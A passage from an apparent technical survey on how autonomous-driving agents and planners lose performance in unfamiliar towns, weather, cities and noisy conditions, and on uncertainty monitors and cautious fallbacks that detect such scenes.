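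Research on image recognition gives this argument strong support. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, evaluated more than 3,000 trained models. They measured each model's accuracy on new images from its training distribution and on images from a different one, such as satellite photographs from later years. They then rescaled both accuracies with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. For many shifts, the models lay close to a straight line:

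Φ⁻¹(unfamiliar accuracy) ≈ a + b × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy)

With b = 1 and a = −0.5, for instance, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar images gets 78% on unfamiliar ones, and a model with 95% gets 87%. Both lose accuracy, but the second is still more accurate. The line explained 99.6% of the variation among 219 models trained on the ImageNet image collection and tested on a newly collected version of it, and 98.4% for the satellite photographs. Training on more data or for longer moved models along the line but rarely off it.

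The pattern has exceptions. Miller and colleagues also trained models to find tumours in tissue images and tested them on images from a new hospital. Models that were 95% accurate on images from the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, to 95% accurate on the new images. The line also fitted poorly when they added certain kinds of artificial noise to the images. None of their tests involved driving.

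Later work found exceptions that more closely resemble shortcuts. A classifier trained on data pooled from several sources can learn to recognise the source instead of the content, and it then fails if the link between source and label changes. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examines a classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst. When the link changed, this accuracy on familiar data did not reliably predict the same accuracy on unfamiliar data. The size of the change was a much better predictor, explaining 86% to 97% of the variation in three datasets.

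Even when a test uses unfamiliar conditions, its ranking of models may not hold for other unfamiliar conditions. *Beyond Random Splits* (2026) ranks models that predict how strongly a drug binds to a protein. The rankings on two kinds of unfamiliar molecule agreed closely (correlation 0.90), but both were largely reversed when the proteins were unfamiliar too (correlations of about −0.73 and −0.77). A driving agent that ranks first with unfamiliar obstacles might likewise do poorly when the traffic is also unfamiliar.

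### The ranking of driving agents

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), a paper on testing language-model agents, proposes judging a leaderboard by how well its ranking predicts the ranking on tasks outside it. Fail2Drive's results make this possible for driving agents. Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of agents and d is the difference between an agent's two ranks. It is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses. On the familiar routes, the order by harmonic mean is PlanT 2.0, SimLingo, TransFuser++, HiP-AD, Orion, UniAD and TCP. On the changed routes, TransFuser++ moves from third to first, PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo each drop one place, and the rest stay where they are. The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/336, or about 0.89.

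Most of this agreement comes from the weak agents. TCP, UniAD and Orion are far behind in both versions and would probably stay behind on any reasonable test. Among the four stronger agents, the correlation is only 0.4 on the harmonic mean and exactly 0 on the success rate. Four agents are too few for a reliable estimate, but a developer would be choosing between these four.

Bench2Drive scores predict the agents' order on Fail2Drive's changed routes less well than scores on Fail2Drive's own familiar routes do. The correlation between the seven agents' Bench2Drive scores and their harmonic means on the changed routes is 0.71. HiP-AD leads SimLingo and TransFuser++ on Bench2Drive, with 86.8 to their 85.1 and 84.2, but the order of these three is reversed on the changed routes. The changes can't fully explain the reversal, because HiP-AD already trailed the other two by more than eight points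 on the familiar routes. Without the paired familiar routes, a tester might have blamed the unfamiliar scenes for HiP-AD's low rank.

Two other comparisons show that the order of leading agents can change even without unfamiliar scenario types. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists scores on Longest6 v2, which has longer routes and simpler scenarios than Bench2Drive. HiP-AD scores 7 there, compared with 22 for SimLingo and 23 for TransFuser++. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares agents on two versions of Bench2Drive with different routes but the same 44 situations. AutoMoT led SimLingo and TransFuser++ by more than four points on the older routes but trailed both by about two on the newer ones.

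A test on familiar scenes can therefore separate strong agents from weak ones, but a lead of a few points on it doesn't reliably identify the best agent for unfamiliar scenes.

Familiar scores are a much poorer guide to an agent's absolute performance. SimLingo and TransFuser++ had nearly the same familiar harmonic mean, 80.9 and 80.8, but scored 62.2 and 67.5 on the changed routes. Reducing each familiar score by the average drop of 16.3% doesn't solve the problem either. It would predict 72.3 for PlanT 2.0, which actually scored 64.8. The error would be far larger for a single category such as behaviour, in which PlanT 2.0 scored 36.7. A company deciding whether an agent is safe enough to use needs to know its absolute performance.

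### Limits of Fail2Drive

Gerstenecker and colleagues chose the changes by hand, so the average drop of 22.8% depends on their choice. The drop would be larger if the benchmark had more behaviour scenes and smaller if it had more robustness scenes. The average doesn't estimate how much worse an agent drives in real unfamiliar conditions, because the number of routes in each class doesn't reflect how often such scenes occur.

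The seven agents are also no longer the strongest. Huang and colleagues list an agent called BridgeDrive with an average success rate of 85.0% over the familiar and changed halves of Fail2Drive's routes, compared with 69.8% for TransFuser++. That average isn't enough to calculate BridgeDrive's generalisation gap, but the agent must succeed on at least 70% of the changed routes, because it can't exceed 100% on the familiar ones.

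Scenes also stop being unfamiliar once developers work on them. Huang and colleagues left the driving agents' networks unchanged and added a program that can take over steering or speed when an agent needs help. A version developed on other routes raised SimLingo's average success rate on Fail2Drive from 67.2% to 80.0%. Revising the program using records of Fail2Drive drives raised the rate to 92.0%. The 80.0% rate is better evidence of how the system handles scenes its developers haven't worked on.

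All the results come from one simulator, CARLA, whose images look artificial. Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that their scores transfer to real roads, though they consider robustness in CARLA necessary for robustness in reality. That is plausible for agents trained in CARLA, but an agent trained on real images might fail in CARLA only because of how the images look.

Fail2Drive's routes are also all in Town13, so it tests some agents on unfamiliar scenes in a town they had trained on. TCP and UniAD had trained on Bench2Drive's clips, which cover all twelve towns. Almost 40% of PlanT 2.0's training data came from Town13, and leaving that data out more than halved its score on the town's 12-kilometre validation routes.

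## New towns, new weather and different traffic

The two routes in each Fail2Drive pair differ in one thing in the scene and share the same town, weather and surrounding traffic. Other experiments change the town, the weather or the traffic instead, and comparing them shows roughly how much each change lowers driving performance.

### CARLA's original split

The first CARLA experiments tested new streets and new weather separately. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their agents in Town 1 in four weathers: clear day, clear sunset, daytime rain and a wet day after rain. They tested the agents in Town 1 and Town 2, in the four training weathers and two new ones: a cloudy day and soft rain at sunset. A drive succeeded if the car reached its goal within the time the route would take at 10 km/h, even if it hit something or ran a red light. The table gives success rates as percentages.

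| Agent and task | Familiar town and weather | New weather | New town | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, straight road, no traffic | 95 | 98 | 97 | 80 |
| Imitation, full route in traffic | 83 | 82 | 38 | 42 |
| Modular, straight road, no traffic | 98 | 100 | 92 | 50 |
| Modular, full route in traffic | 77 | 89 | 24 | 44 |

In traffic, the new weather lowered the imitation agent's success rate by one percentage point, and the new town, Town 2, lowered it by 45. Longer routes can't explain the drop, because routes averaged 360 metres in Town 2 and 770 in Town 1. The agent could still follow a straight road in Town 2, but it had trouble at junctions. On routes with a single turn and no traffic, its success rate fell from 89% in Town 1 to 59% in Town 2.

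Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, which covered four weather conditions but only one town. An agent that sees the same street in rain and sunshine can learn to ignore the weather, but it can't learn from a single town which features of the streets to ignore. The new weather conditions were also close to familiar ones, since the agents had trained in daytime rain and at sunset. The experiment therefore doesn't show that new weather is always a smaller problem than a new town.

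On straight roads, a new town or new weather alone did little harm, but together they cut the modular agent's success rate from 98% to 50%. Its vision failed systematically when the weather was difficult and the town unfamiliar. The imitation agent's success rate fell from 95% to 80%, though with about 25 drives per condition, part of that drop could be chance. On full routes, adding new weather to the new town did not make results worse, perhaps because the town alone caused most drives to fail.

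### How Town 2 stopped being a test

Two years later, a camera agent in *Learning by Cheating* (2019) succeeded on 99% to 100% of the same tasks in Town 2. It had learned by copying a privileged agent, partly in states it reached through its own driving. Later agents could not do measurably better, so the benchmark could no longer distinguish between good agents.

Part of the reason is that Town 2 is fairly similar to Town 1. *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (2021) describes Town 1 as a town of one-lane roads and T-junctions, and Town 2 as a smaller version with different textures. An agent that learns to ignore textures has therefore solved most of the problem of driving in Town 2, without ever encountering a roundabout or a road with several lanes.

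A held-out town also becomes a less reliable test when researchers keep using it to choose between designs. Suppose a group builds 20 versions of an agent, all of which would succeed on 80% of drives in the long run, and tests each on the same 25 routes. On average, the highest-scoring version will succeed on about 93% of those routes through luck alone. The group publishes that version, and the next group builds on it. The published scores then partly reflect how well each design happens to suit those 25 routes, even though nobody has trained an agent in the test town.

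*Learning by Cheating* did not tune any settings on Town 2, but it built on network designs that other researchers had already compared there, so selection could still have influenced its agent. In most conditions, the new agent had at most a tenth as many collisions and red-light violations per kilometre as its predecessor. Selection among similar agents would produce a much smaller change, so luck doesn't account for all of the progress.

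*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) introduced a stricter benchmark, NoCrash, a few months before *Learning by Cheating*. NoCrash counts collisions as failures and adds dense traffic but keeps the same two towns. A program that builds a new town for every test would avoid the problem of reuse.

Bench2Drive does not reserve any towns or weather conditions for testing. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the benchmark's official training set covers 23 weather conditions, and Ling and colleagues give the same number for its test routes. A high Bench2Drive score is therefore no evidence that an agent can handle new towns or new weather.

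### New graphics brought the weather gap back

The old split became difficult again with CARLA 0.9.6, which changed how the simulator renders images. The agent from *Learning by Cheating*, retrained on the new version, did much worse in the NoCrash test weathers. The table shows the success rates in Town 2, in per cent, for this agent and the privileged agent it was trained to imitate.

| Traffic | Camera agent, familiar weather | Camera agent, new weather | Privileged agent, familiar weather | Privileged agent, new weather |
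|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Regular | 94 | 62 | 95 | 93 |
| Dense | 51 | 39 | 46 | 45 |

The privileged agent receives a map instead of images, so weather doesn't affect its input. It lost at most two points, which means the camera agent's drop came from the change in its images. On a real road, rain also lengthens braking distances, and a test that changes only the images would miss this.

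The drop probably came from low sun on wet roads. The retrained agent still succeeded on every drive in the original benchmark's two test weathers. NoCrash replaces one of them, a cloudy noon after rain, with a sunset after rain, but it also counts collisions, so the weather may not be the only cause. *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (2019) describes another agent that ran out of time in the NoCrash weathers because it stopped whenever it faced sun reflections on the ground. An agent can succeed in one new weather and fail in another, so an average over "new weather" depends on which weathers the tester picks.

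When both the town and the weather were new, agents' scores on the updated benchmark again differed clearly. *Learning to drive from a world on rails* (2021) lists success rates of 36%, 36% and 12% in empty, regular and dense traffic for the method from *Learning by Cheating*. Its own agent, which also trained only in Town 1, reached 78%, 82% and 66%. Before the CARLA update, the *Learning by Cheating* method had scored 100%, 94% and 85% in the same town and weathers. Scores from different CARLA versions therefore can't be compared, even if the benchmark has the same name.

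### Recent evidence on weather and lighting

In newer closed-loop tests, Mallak and Maalouf's agents lost as much performance when day changed to night as when rural roads changed to urban ones. Many studies change several conditions at once. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) mentions an agent that trained in the late evening and then drove at clear noon or in hard rain. If it failed in the rain, the cause could be either the change in light or the rain.

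*RoboDriveVLM* (2025) tests DriveVLM, an agent based on a vision-language model, on altered images from recorded drives and compares its plans with the paths actually driven. The average L2 error was 0.69 metres on normal images. At the hardest setting, it rose to 0.94 metres in darkness, 0.92 in excessive brightness and in snow, 0.82 in fog and 0.75 in rain. Light rain gave a larger error (0.79 metres) than heavy rain, so differences of a few centimetres mean little. The test is also open-loop, so an agent can keep its error low while perceiving little of the scene.

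Object detectors show a similar order. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), night reduced detection performance most and fog had no measurable effect. Rain reduced the performance of YOLOv8n, a small detector, by 29% and snow by 24%. For Faster R-CNN, an older and larger design, the reductions were 19% and 16%. These losses don't translate directly into driving errors, because missing a distant parked car may not change the drive, while missing a pedestrian may cause a crash.

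An agent might also adapt to bad conditions while it drives. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui et al., 2026) adjusts about 0.1% of an agent's parameters during use. The adjustment makes the agent's perception more confident and brings its earlier plans closer to the path the car actually took. Under severe image corruption, it undid on average 36% of the increase in L2 error and 30% of the increase in collision rate, but only 9% of the drop in PDMS on NAVSIM.

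The method may work less well in a closed loop, where the car follows the agent's own plan. On recordings, the car's actual path is the human driver's, so comparing the plan with it gives the agent information about good driving. In a closed loop, the car could match the plan closely while drifting off the road.

### Leaving Town13 out of training

CARLA's Town13 benchmark is a harder version of the original town test, with long routes and 36 scenario types. Gerstenecker and colleagues trained PlanT 2.0 with and without data from that town and compared both versions with TransFuser++.

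| Agent | Normalised Driving Score, trained with Town13 | Trained without it | Route completed, with (%) | Route completed, without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 28.6 | 13.4 | 90.6 | 83.4 |
| TF++ | 4.94 | 2.12 | 68.5 | 50.2 |

PlanT 2.0 and TF++ both lost more than half their score when trained without the Town13 data. PlanT 2.0 still completed most of each route, so its lower score came mainly from more infractions. It receives no camera images, so unfamiliar textures can't explain the drop. TF++ scored so low even with the data that we can conclude little from its drop. For comparison, the rule-based expert scored 61.6.

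The new town is only one possible explanation for the drop in score from about 28 to about 13. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the Town13 data, nearly 40% of the total, they repeated samples from the other towns to keep the dataset the same size. The agent therefore also trained on less varied driving, which could have made it worse in any town. To separate the two causes, a tester could remove the same amount of data from the other towns instead. If the score again fell to about 13, reduced variety would be the main cause, but if it stayed near 28, the main cause would be unfamiliarity with Town13.

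*Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) trains agents in Towns 5 and 6 and tests them in Towns 3 and 4, always at clear noon and with no other road users, which rules out weather and traffic as causes of failure. However, the agents receive no route instructions, so at a junction with several possible turns they can't know which one the test requires. The paper therefore limits its claims to this setting.

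### One training town, four test towns

Agents trained in only one town can do badly in new ones. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compares three reinforcement-learning agents that were trained in Town 2 and tested there and in four other towns. The paper's own agent, also called DriveVLM-RL, receives part of its reward from a vision-language model that assesses how risky a scene is. This model is needed only during training. Its predecessor, VLM-RL, uses a simpler comparison between images and fixed descriptions, and ChatScene-PPO has a hand-designed reward. The table gives success rates in per cent.

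| Test town | ChatScene-PPO | VLM-RL | DriveVLM-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town 2 (training town) | 40 | 40 | 57 |
| Town 1 | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| Town 3 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Town 4 | 10 | 17 | 7 |
| Town 5 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Average of the four new towns | 14 | 7 | 6 |

DriveVLM-RL was the best agent in Town 2, where the agents were trained, but had the lowest average success rate in the new towns. These averages come from few drives. If each agent drove ten routes in every town with each of its three training runs, as in Town 2, DriveVLM-RL succeeded on 7 of 120 drives in the new towns and VLM-RL on 8. The two are effectively tied, but all three agents clearly did much worse than in Town 2.

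Some of the drop may come from longer routes, because an agent that makes the same number of mistakes per kilometre completes fewer of them. Dividing the distance driven by the share of the route completed suggests that routes in Town 1 were about twice as long as in Town 2, and those in Town 4 several times as long. Length doesn't seem to explain the drop in Towns 3 and 5, where routes appear to be about as long as in Town 2 or slightly shorter. DriveVLM-RL succeeded on only 10% of routes in Town 3 and 3% in Town 5.

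Huang and colleagues emphasise that DriveVLM-RL had the slowest collisions in every new town, averaging 4.9 km/h compared with about 11 km/h for the other two agents. Slower collisions are less dangerous, but DriveVLM-RL collided more often than VLM-RL in Towns 3, 4 and 5, so it was not safer in every respect. The speeds also depend on very few collisions. In Town 5, VLM-RL averaged 0.03 collisions per drive, or one collision in 30 drives.

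The same agents also drove in Town 2 with different amounts of traffic. They had trained with 20 other vehicles.

| Other vehicles | ChatScene-PPO | VLM-RL | DriveVLM-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 77 | 70 |
| 20 (as in training) | 40 | 40 | 57 |
| 40 | 20 | 27 | 33 |

All three agents had trained in traffic but did better on empty streets, because those are easier to drive. Doubling the number of vehicles made every agent worse, but each agent's performance fell more, on average, in the four new towns. It is hard to tell how much of the loss in dense traffic comes from unfamiliarity. In *Learning by Cheating*, CARLA's own autopilot, which wasn't trained on any data, succeeded on only about 60% of drives in dense traffic, so much of the difficulty comes from the congestion itself.

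### American-trained planners in German cities

Real traffic differs between cities in more than the number of cars. In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro and colleagues measured how much worse planners trained on nuPlan drive in four German cities and San Francisco. The planners receive no images, so weather and textures don't affect the results.

Canevaro and colleagues cut drone recordings into 18-second test episodes, chose one moving vehicle in each as the ego vehicle, and converted the maps to nuPlan's format. The planner receives three seconds of history and then drives for the remaining 15. A drone records people whom a car's sensors would miss behind a parked van. Those people are missing from recordings made from a car, so a planner that leaves the recorded path may drive through a place where somebody was standing without the simulation registering a collision.

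Before any planner was tested, each human drive was replayed, and episodes with collisions, departures from the road or too little progress were discarded. The rest were checked by eye. This left 1,182 scenarios: 490 in Sindelfingen, 206 in Stuttgart, 205 in Munich, 180 in San Francisco and 101 in Berlin. The table gives the results when other road users repeat their recorded movements. The last two columns are for the new cities.

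| Planner | Method | nuPlan score | Score in new cities | No at-fault collision (%) | Covered at least 20% of the human's distance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 48.1 | 89.3 | 66.7 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.3 | 34.0 | 86.0 | 52.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 37.5 | 78.9 | 63.3 |
| PLUTO | Imitation and rules | 92.9 | 36.7 | 89.0 | 52.7 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 72.6 | 89.3 | 91.4 |
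| Replayed human drive | None | 96.4 | 90.7 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

Four of the planners scored within about four points of each other on nuPlan, so a developer could not have predicted from those scores that one of them, CaRL, would beat the other three by more than 24 points in the new cities.

In many of the failed drives, the car hardly moved. PlanTF covered less than a fifth of the human driver's distance in nearly half of its drives. Canevaro and colleagues conclude that imitation planners tend to fail dangerously, while the rule-based planner tends to fail cautiously. Diffusion Planner's results fit that conclusion, since it caused a collision in about one drive in five. PLUTO's results fit it less well, because PLUTO collided about as often as the rule-based planner and stalled more often.

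PLUTO's score rose from 36.7 to 63.0 when the other vehicles followed a simple driver model instead of repeating their recorded movements, perhaps because the modelled drivers leave more space. CaRL still led with 70.3, and the other three planners scored about 50.

CaRL's advantage may come from several sources. It trained by driving, so it had to recover from its own mistakes, and it trained with both recorded and reactive traffic. Its reward closely matches what the nuPlan score measures, but PDM-Closed has a similar objective and still did badly, so a matching objective is not enough. The comparison included only one reinforcement-learning planner, so it can't show that reinforcement learning is better in general.

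The average also depends on the mix of cities. Sindelfingen supplies 41% of the scenarios, and there PLUTO scored 11.9 and Diffusion Planner 49.2. If every city counted equally, PLUTO would score about 47 and Diffusion Planner about 33, which reverses their order. CaRL would stay at about 73. PDM-Closed scored 77.8 in San Francisco but 27.2 in Sindelfingen, so local streets and traffic evidently affect its score more than whether a city is new. Canevaro and colleagues have not yet separated the effects of road layout, crowding and local driving habits.

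### Looser scoring rules for the new cities

Canevaro and colleagues relaxed several of nuPlan's limits for the new scenarios because the replayed human drives scored only about 65 instead of 90 under the original limits.

| Limit | Original | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Distance outside the drivable area | 0.3 m | 3.0 m |
| Distance against the driving direction before a serious violation | 6 m | 10 m |
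| Minimum time to collision | 1.0 s | 0.5 s |
| Maximum forward acceleration | 2.4 m/s² | 4.0 m/s² |

The change is reasonable because a careful driver in a crowded street may pass close to people or use the opposite lane, and a score that treats this as a failure doesn't measure safety. But a car that strays two metres outside the mapped road now passes a check it would have failed on nuPlan.

The two score columns therefore use different rules. Relaxing a limit can only raise a score, so under the original rules every planner's score would have fallen at least as much. Part of that larger fall would be spurious, as the human score of 65 shows. Comparing planners in the new cities is fairer because the same limits apply to all of them, but a planner that often uses the opposite lane still gains more from the relaxed limits than one that waits behind an obstacle. CaRL sometimes crosses into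 that lane to avoid pedestrians.

InterPlan, an earlier benchmark, does the opposite by keeping nuPlan's cities and adding rare situations. It has 80 handmade scenarios, each worth 1.25 points of the average, so a few scenes can noticeably change a planner's score. Canevaro and colleagues also note that interPlan changes how nuPlan's measures work, while they changed only the limits.

### Noise in the steering and acceleration

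In a separate track, Canevaro and colleagues left the streets unchanged and added random noise to the planner's commands at every step, in two forms. White noise is a fresh random draw each time, so its errors partly cancel out. Drifting noise carries over from one step to the next:

next disturbance = (1 − 2Δt) × current disturbance + σ × √Δt × random draw

Here Δt is the length of a step in seconds and σ sets the strength. This disturbance fades over about half a second, so it pushes the car the same way for several steps, much like a crosswind. For small steps, its typical size settles at about σ/2, half that of white noise with the same σ. The table gives the scores on nuPlan's familiar scenes at the highest setting, averaged over three runs.

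| Planner | No noise | White noise | Drifting noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 76.5 | 70.5 |
| PlanTF | 84.3 | 52.0 | 42.7 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 63.4 | 52.9 |
| PLUTO | 92.9 | 67.9 | 63.4 |
| CaRL | 93.9 | 88.4 | 87.1 |

Drifting noise harmed every planner more, although it was typically smaller, because its errors build up instead of cancelling out. In one example, Diffusion Planner slid slowly from the middle of its lane into oncoming traffic. The imitation planners had trained on artificially displaced positions, but this evidently didn't teach them to correct for steady drift.

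Every planner lost fewer points to this noise than to the move to new cities. The two losses were closest for PlanTF, which lost 42 points to drifting noise and 50 to the new cities. The comparison depends on how strong the tester makes the noise, and these tests used standard stress levels rather than noise measured on a real car.

Canevaro and colleagues also combined noise with the new cities. Their scores suggest that the combined effect is less than additive, although they describe it as more than additive. Drifting noise at the highest setting lowered PlanTF's score by 42 points on familiar streets but by only 11 in the new cities, where it scored 34 without noise. Its relative loss was also smaller in the new cities, 32% compared with 49%, and the same holds for the other four planners. This is probably because a planner that hardly moves in a crowded street fails there with or without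 noise.

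## Recognising an unfamiliar scene and falling back

A single driving score combines three abilities: detecting that a scene is unfamiliar, getting through it safely, and adapting afterwards. A planner that hardly moves in a crowded street therefore gets a low score, though it may have detected that the scene is unfamiliar or may just have produced a bad plan. An agent can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, it could get past a zebra on the road safely by braking exactly as it would for a pedestrian, without detecting anything unusual. Another agent might detect that a roundabout is unfamiliar and still drive into the kerb.

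### How CARNOVEL tested the three abilities

In 2020, Filos and colleagues introduced CARNOVEL, a CARLA benchmark that measures the abilities separately, together with a method called robust imitative planning. The method uses an ensemble, which is a group of networks trained for the same task:

1. Each network trains on a random resample of the same expert drives. It learns to rate a plan by the logarithm of the probability that the expert would drive it.
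2. In a new scene, every network rates the possible plans.
3. The planner chooses the plan whose worst rating is highest, while also favouring plans that end near the goal.
4. The variance of the ratings for the chosen plan measures how unfamiliar the scene is. If it exceeds a threshold, the agent can ask a human for help or switch to a safe fallback.

The networks tend to agree on scenes like those in their training data, but nothing in that data makes them agree on other scenes. The table shows invented ratings from three networks trained without any roundabouts.

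| Plan | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Worst rating | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the island | −1 | −9 | −8 | −9 | 12.7 |
| Sharp turn against the traffic | −8 | −1 | −9 | −9 | 12.7 |
| Around the island | −3 | −4 | −2 | −4 | 0.7 |

An agent with only network 1 would drive across the island. An agent using the ensemble goes around it and doesn't ask for help, because the networks roughly agree on that plan. It would ask for help if they also disagreed about the best plan available.

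All agents trained in CARLA's Town 1 and then drove in four types of scene: turns that are not right-angled, hills, roundabouts and a busy town. A drive succeeded if the car reached its destination without an infraction. The table gives the percentage of successful drives, based on 40 to 110 drives per scene type.

| Agent | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional imitation | 65.7 | 60.0 | 20.0 | 5.5 |
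| Learning by Cheating, camera agent | 0.0 | 50.0 | 8.0 | 20.0 |
| Learning by Cheating, privileged agent | 2.9 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 65.5 |
| One rating network | 74.3 | 70.0 | 20.0 | 47.1 |
| Ensemble, best rating | 68.6 | 75.0 | 6.0 | 50.9 |
| Ensemble, average rating | 84.3 | 97.5 | 38.0 | 64.5 |
| Ensemble, worst rating | 87.1 | 87.5 | 42.0 | 62.7 |

Choosing plans by their best rating gave 6% success at roundabouts, while choosing them by their worst rating gave 42%, so using several networks helped only when the planner was also cautious. Choosing by the average rating worked about as well as choosing by the worst because the ratings are logarithms, and one very low rating pulls the average down sharply.

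These success rates are the evidence for recovery, which Filos and colleagues define as succeeding in unfamiliar scenes where agents without an uncertainty estimate fail. To test detection, they collected 50 crashes per method and checked the uncertainty four seconds before each one. The ensemble's variance was a useful warning, but the single network's rating was not. To test adaptation, they had the agent request a demonstration from CARLA's autopilot whenever the variance was too high, and then update its networks. Its success rate rose with the number of demonstrations. They plot the detection and adaptation results but give no summary number for either. They also warn that an agent adapting this way can forget what it had learned.

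The method also has a weakness that CARNOVEL doesn't test. All the networks may learn the same shortcut, such as reacting to traffic cones. They would then all plan to drive into an obstacle that isn't marked by cones, and the variance would be too low to flag the scene as unfamiliar.

### Whether unfamiliarity predicts failure

Recent work suggests that a monitor should learn to predict failures instead of looking for unfamiliar scenes. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) compared both approaches on VAD, using nuScenes recordings, in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*. They counted a plan as a failure if it was on average more than two metres from the human driver's path or caused a collision that the human avoided. They measured each monitor by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing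 gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| What the monitor uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity of the camera features | 0.50 |
| Unfamiliarity of the bird's-eye-view features | 0.53 |
| VAD's internal planning features, trained on failures | 0.84 |
| The car's motion, command and planned path, trained on failures | 0.90 |

The unfamiliarity scores were almost useless here, although the same kind of score helped predict errors in a network that draws lane maps (AUROC up to 0.73). The test recordings come from the same dataset as the training recordings, so unfamiliarity might still predict failures in snow or in a new country.

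The trained monitors look better than they are, because most of these failures are disagreements with the human driver, often about speed. When Advani and colleagues defined failure as passing within a metre of another road user, no monitor scored above 0.71.

Monitors trained on failures have also outperformed ensembles. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a small network to predict whether a plan would bring the car too close to another road user. Its AUROC was 0.90 for UniAD and 0.91 for VAD, compared with 0.82 and 0.70 for an ensemble of five copies of the planner. Ensemble ideas can still help a little. Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025), in *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, had one network produce 128 candidate plans at each moment, and a simple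 safety rule based on their spread raised the network's driving score in CARLA by 1.7%.

Even the better monitors raise too many false alarms for everyday use. The monitor that Xiong and colleagues trained missed about half of the dangerous episodes at a rate of one false alarm every two minutes. It caught 71% to 84% of them only at a rate of one every 30 seconds. One false alarm per hour would be more realistic for a car in service, but the test recordings total only 50 minutes, too short to measure such a rate.

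Developers can remove many false alarms by requiring a warning to persist. *LSRE* (2025) used this method to reduce the share of frames with a false alarm from 8.29% to 0.98% in 30 minutes of normal CARLA driving. But such a filter can delay a justified alarm, and Hodge and colleagues point out that monitors need to catch sudden changes as well as slow ones.

A threshold that works on familiar roads may also fail on unfamiliar ones. The monitor in *Gating Before Commitment* (2026) raised 0.34 false alarms per minute on ordinary city streets and 7.5 per minute on motorways, which were outside the conditions it was designed for. The motorway data had five times as many readings per second, which made alarms easier to trigger, so the comparison is approximate.

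### Counting needless stops

Suppose an agent never fails in familiar scenes, fails in 40% of unfamiliar ones, and stops safely whenever its detector raises an alarm. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026) provides realistic rates for such a detector. The detector in that paper caught 52.9% of anomalies at a 5% false-alarm rate and 23.4% at a 1% rate.

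If 100 of 10,000 scenes are unfamiliar, the agent would fail in 40 of those 100 without a detector. At the 5% setting, the detector flags about 53 of the unfamiliar scenes. The agent would have failed in 21 of these and managed the other 32. The agent also stops in 495 of the 9,900 familiar scenes, which brings the total to 527 needless stops, or about 25 for each failure avoided.

| Unfamiliar scenes | False-alarm rate | Failures avoided | Needless stops | Needless stops per failure avoided |
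|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 106 | 634 | 6 |
| 5% | 1% | 47 | 165 | 3.5 |
| 1% | 5% | 21 | 527 | 25 |
| 1% | 1% | 9 | 113 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2 | 503 | 238 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 1 | 101 | 108 |

The rarer unfamiliar scenes are, the more needless stops the agent makes for each failure it avoids, even though the detector is equally good in every row with the same false-alarm rate. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% reduces the needless stops but also more than halves the number of failures avoided. The calculation assumes that the detector is no more likely to flag an unfamiliar scene in which the agent would fail than one the agent could handle. A monitor trained on failures would do better.

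### What stopping can and cannot prevent

Emergency braking helps less when another car is coming straight at the ego vehicle than when the obstacle is stationary. Xiong and colleagues let their monitor trigger full braking in NeuroNCAP, a simulator of near-collisions built from real recordings. UniAD's overall collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7%. The rate fell from 36.6% to 0.6% with a stationary obstacle, but only from 85.2% to 55.6% with oncoming traffic. Every scenario in NeuroNCAP is dangerous, so the experiment could not measure how often the car would brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic.

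Too much caution also lowers an agent's driving scores. In *Centaur*, Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025) replaced an agent's plan on NAVSIM with a cautious one whenever its uncertainty was high. The share of plans without an at-fault collision rose from 98.4% to between 99.1% and 99.7%, but the progress score fell from 86.5 to between 8 and 13, and the PDMS from 90.3 to between 63 and 66. Progress can fall that far only if the car uses the cautious plan almost all the time, yet the accuracy reported for the best uncertainty measure implies alarms in only about 30% of scenes. The drop therefore shows the effect of near-constant caution, and a better-tuned fallback should lower the scores less.

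The agent can try to improve its plan instead of stopping. Sima and colleagues adjusted the network slightly during use so that it gave high ratings to fewer directions, which raised the PDMS to 92.6 with almost no loss of progress. This helps when the agent is unsure, but in one of their examples it could not change a confident wrong plan.

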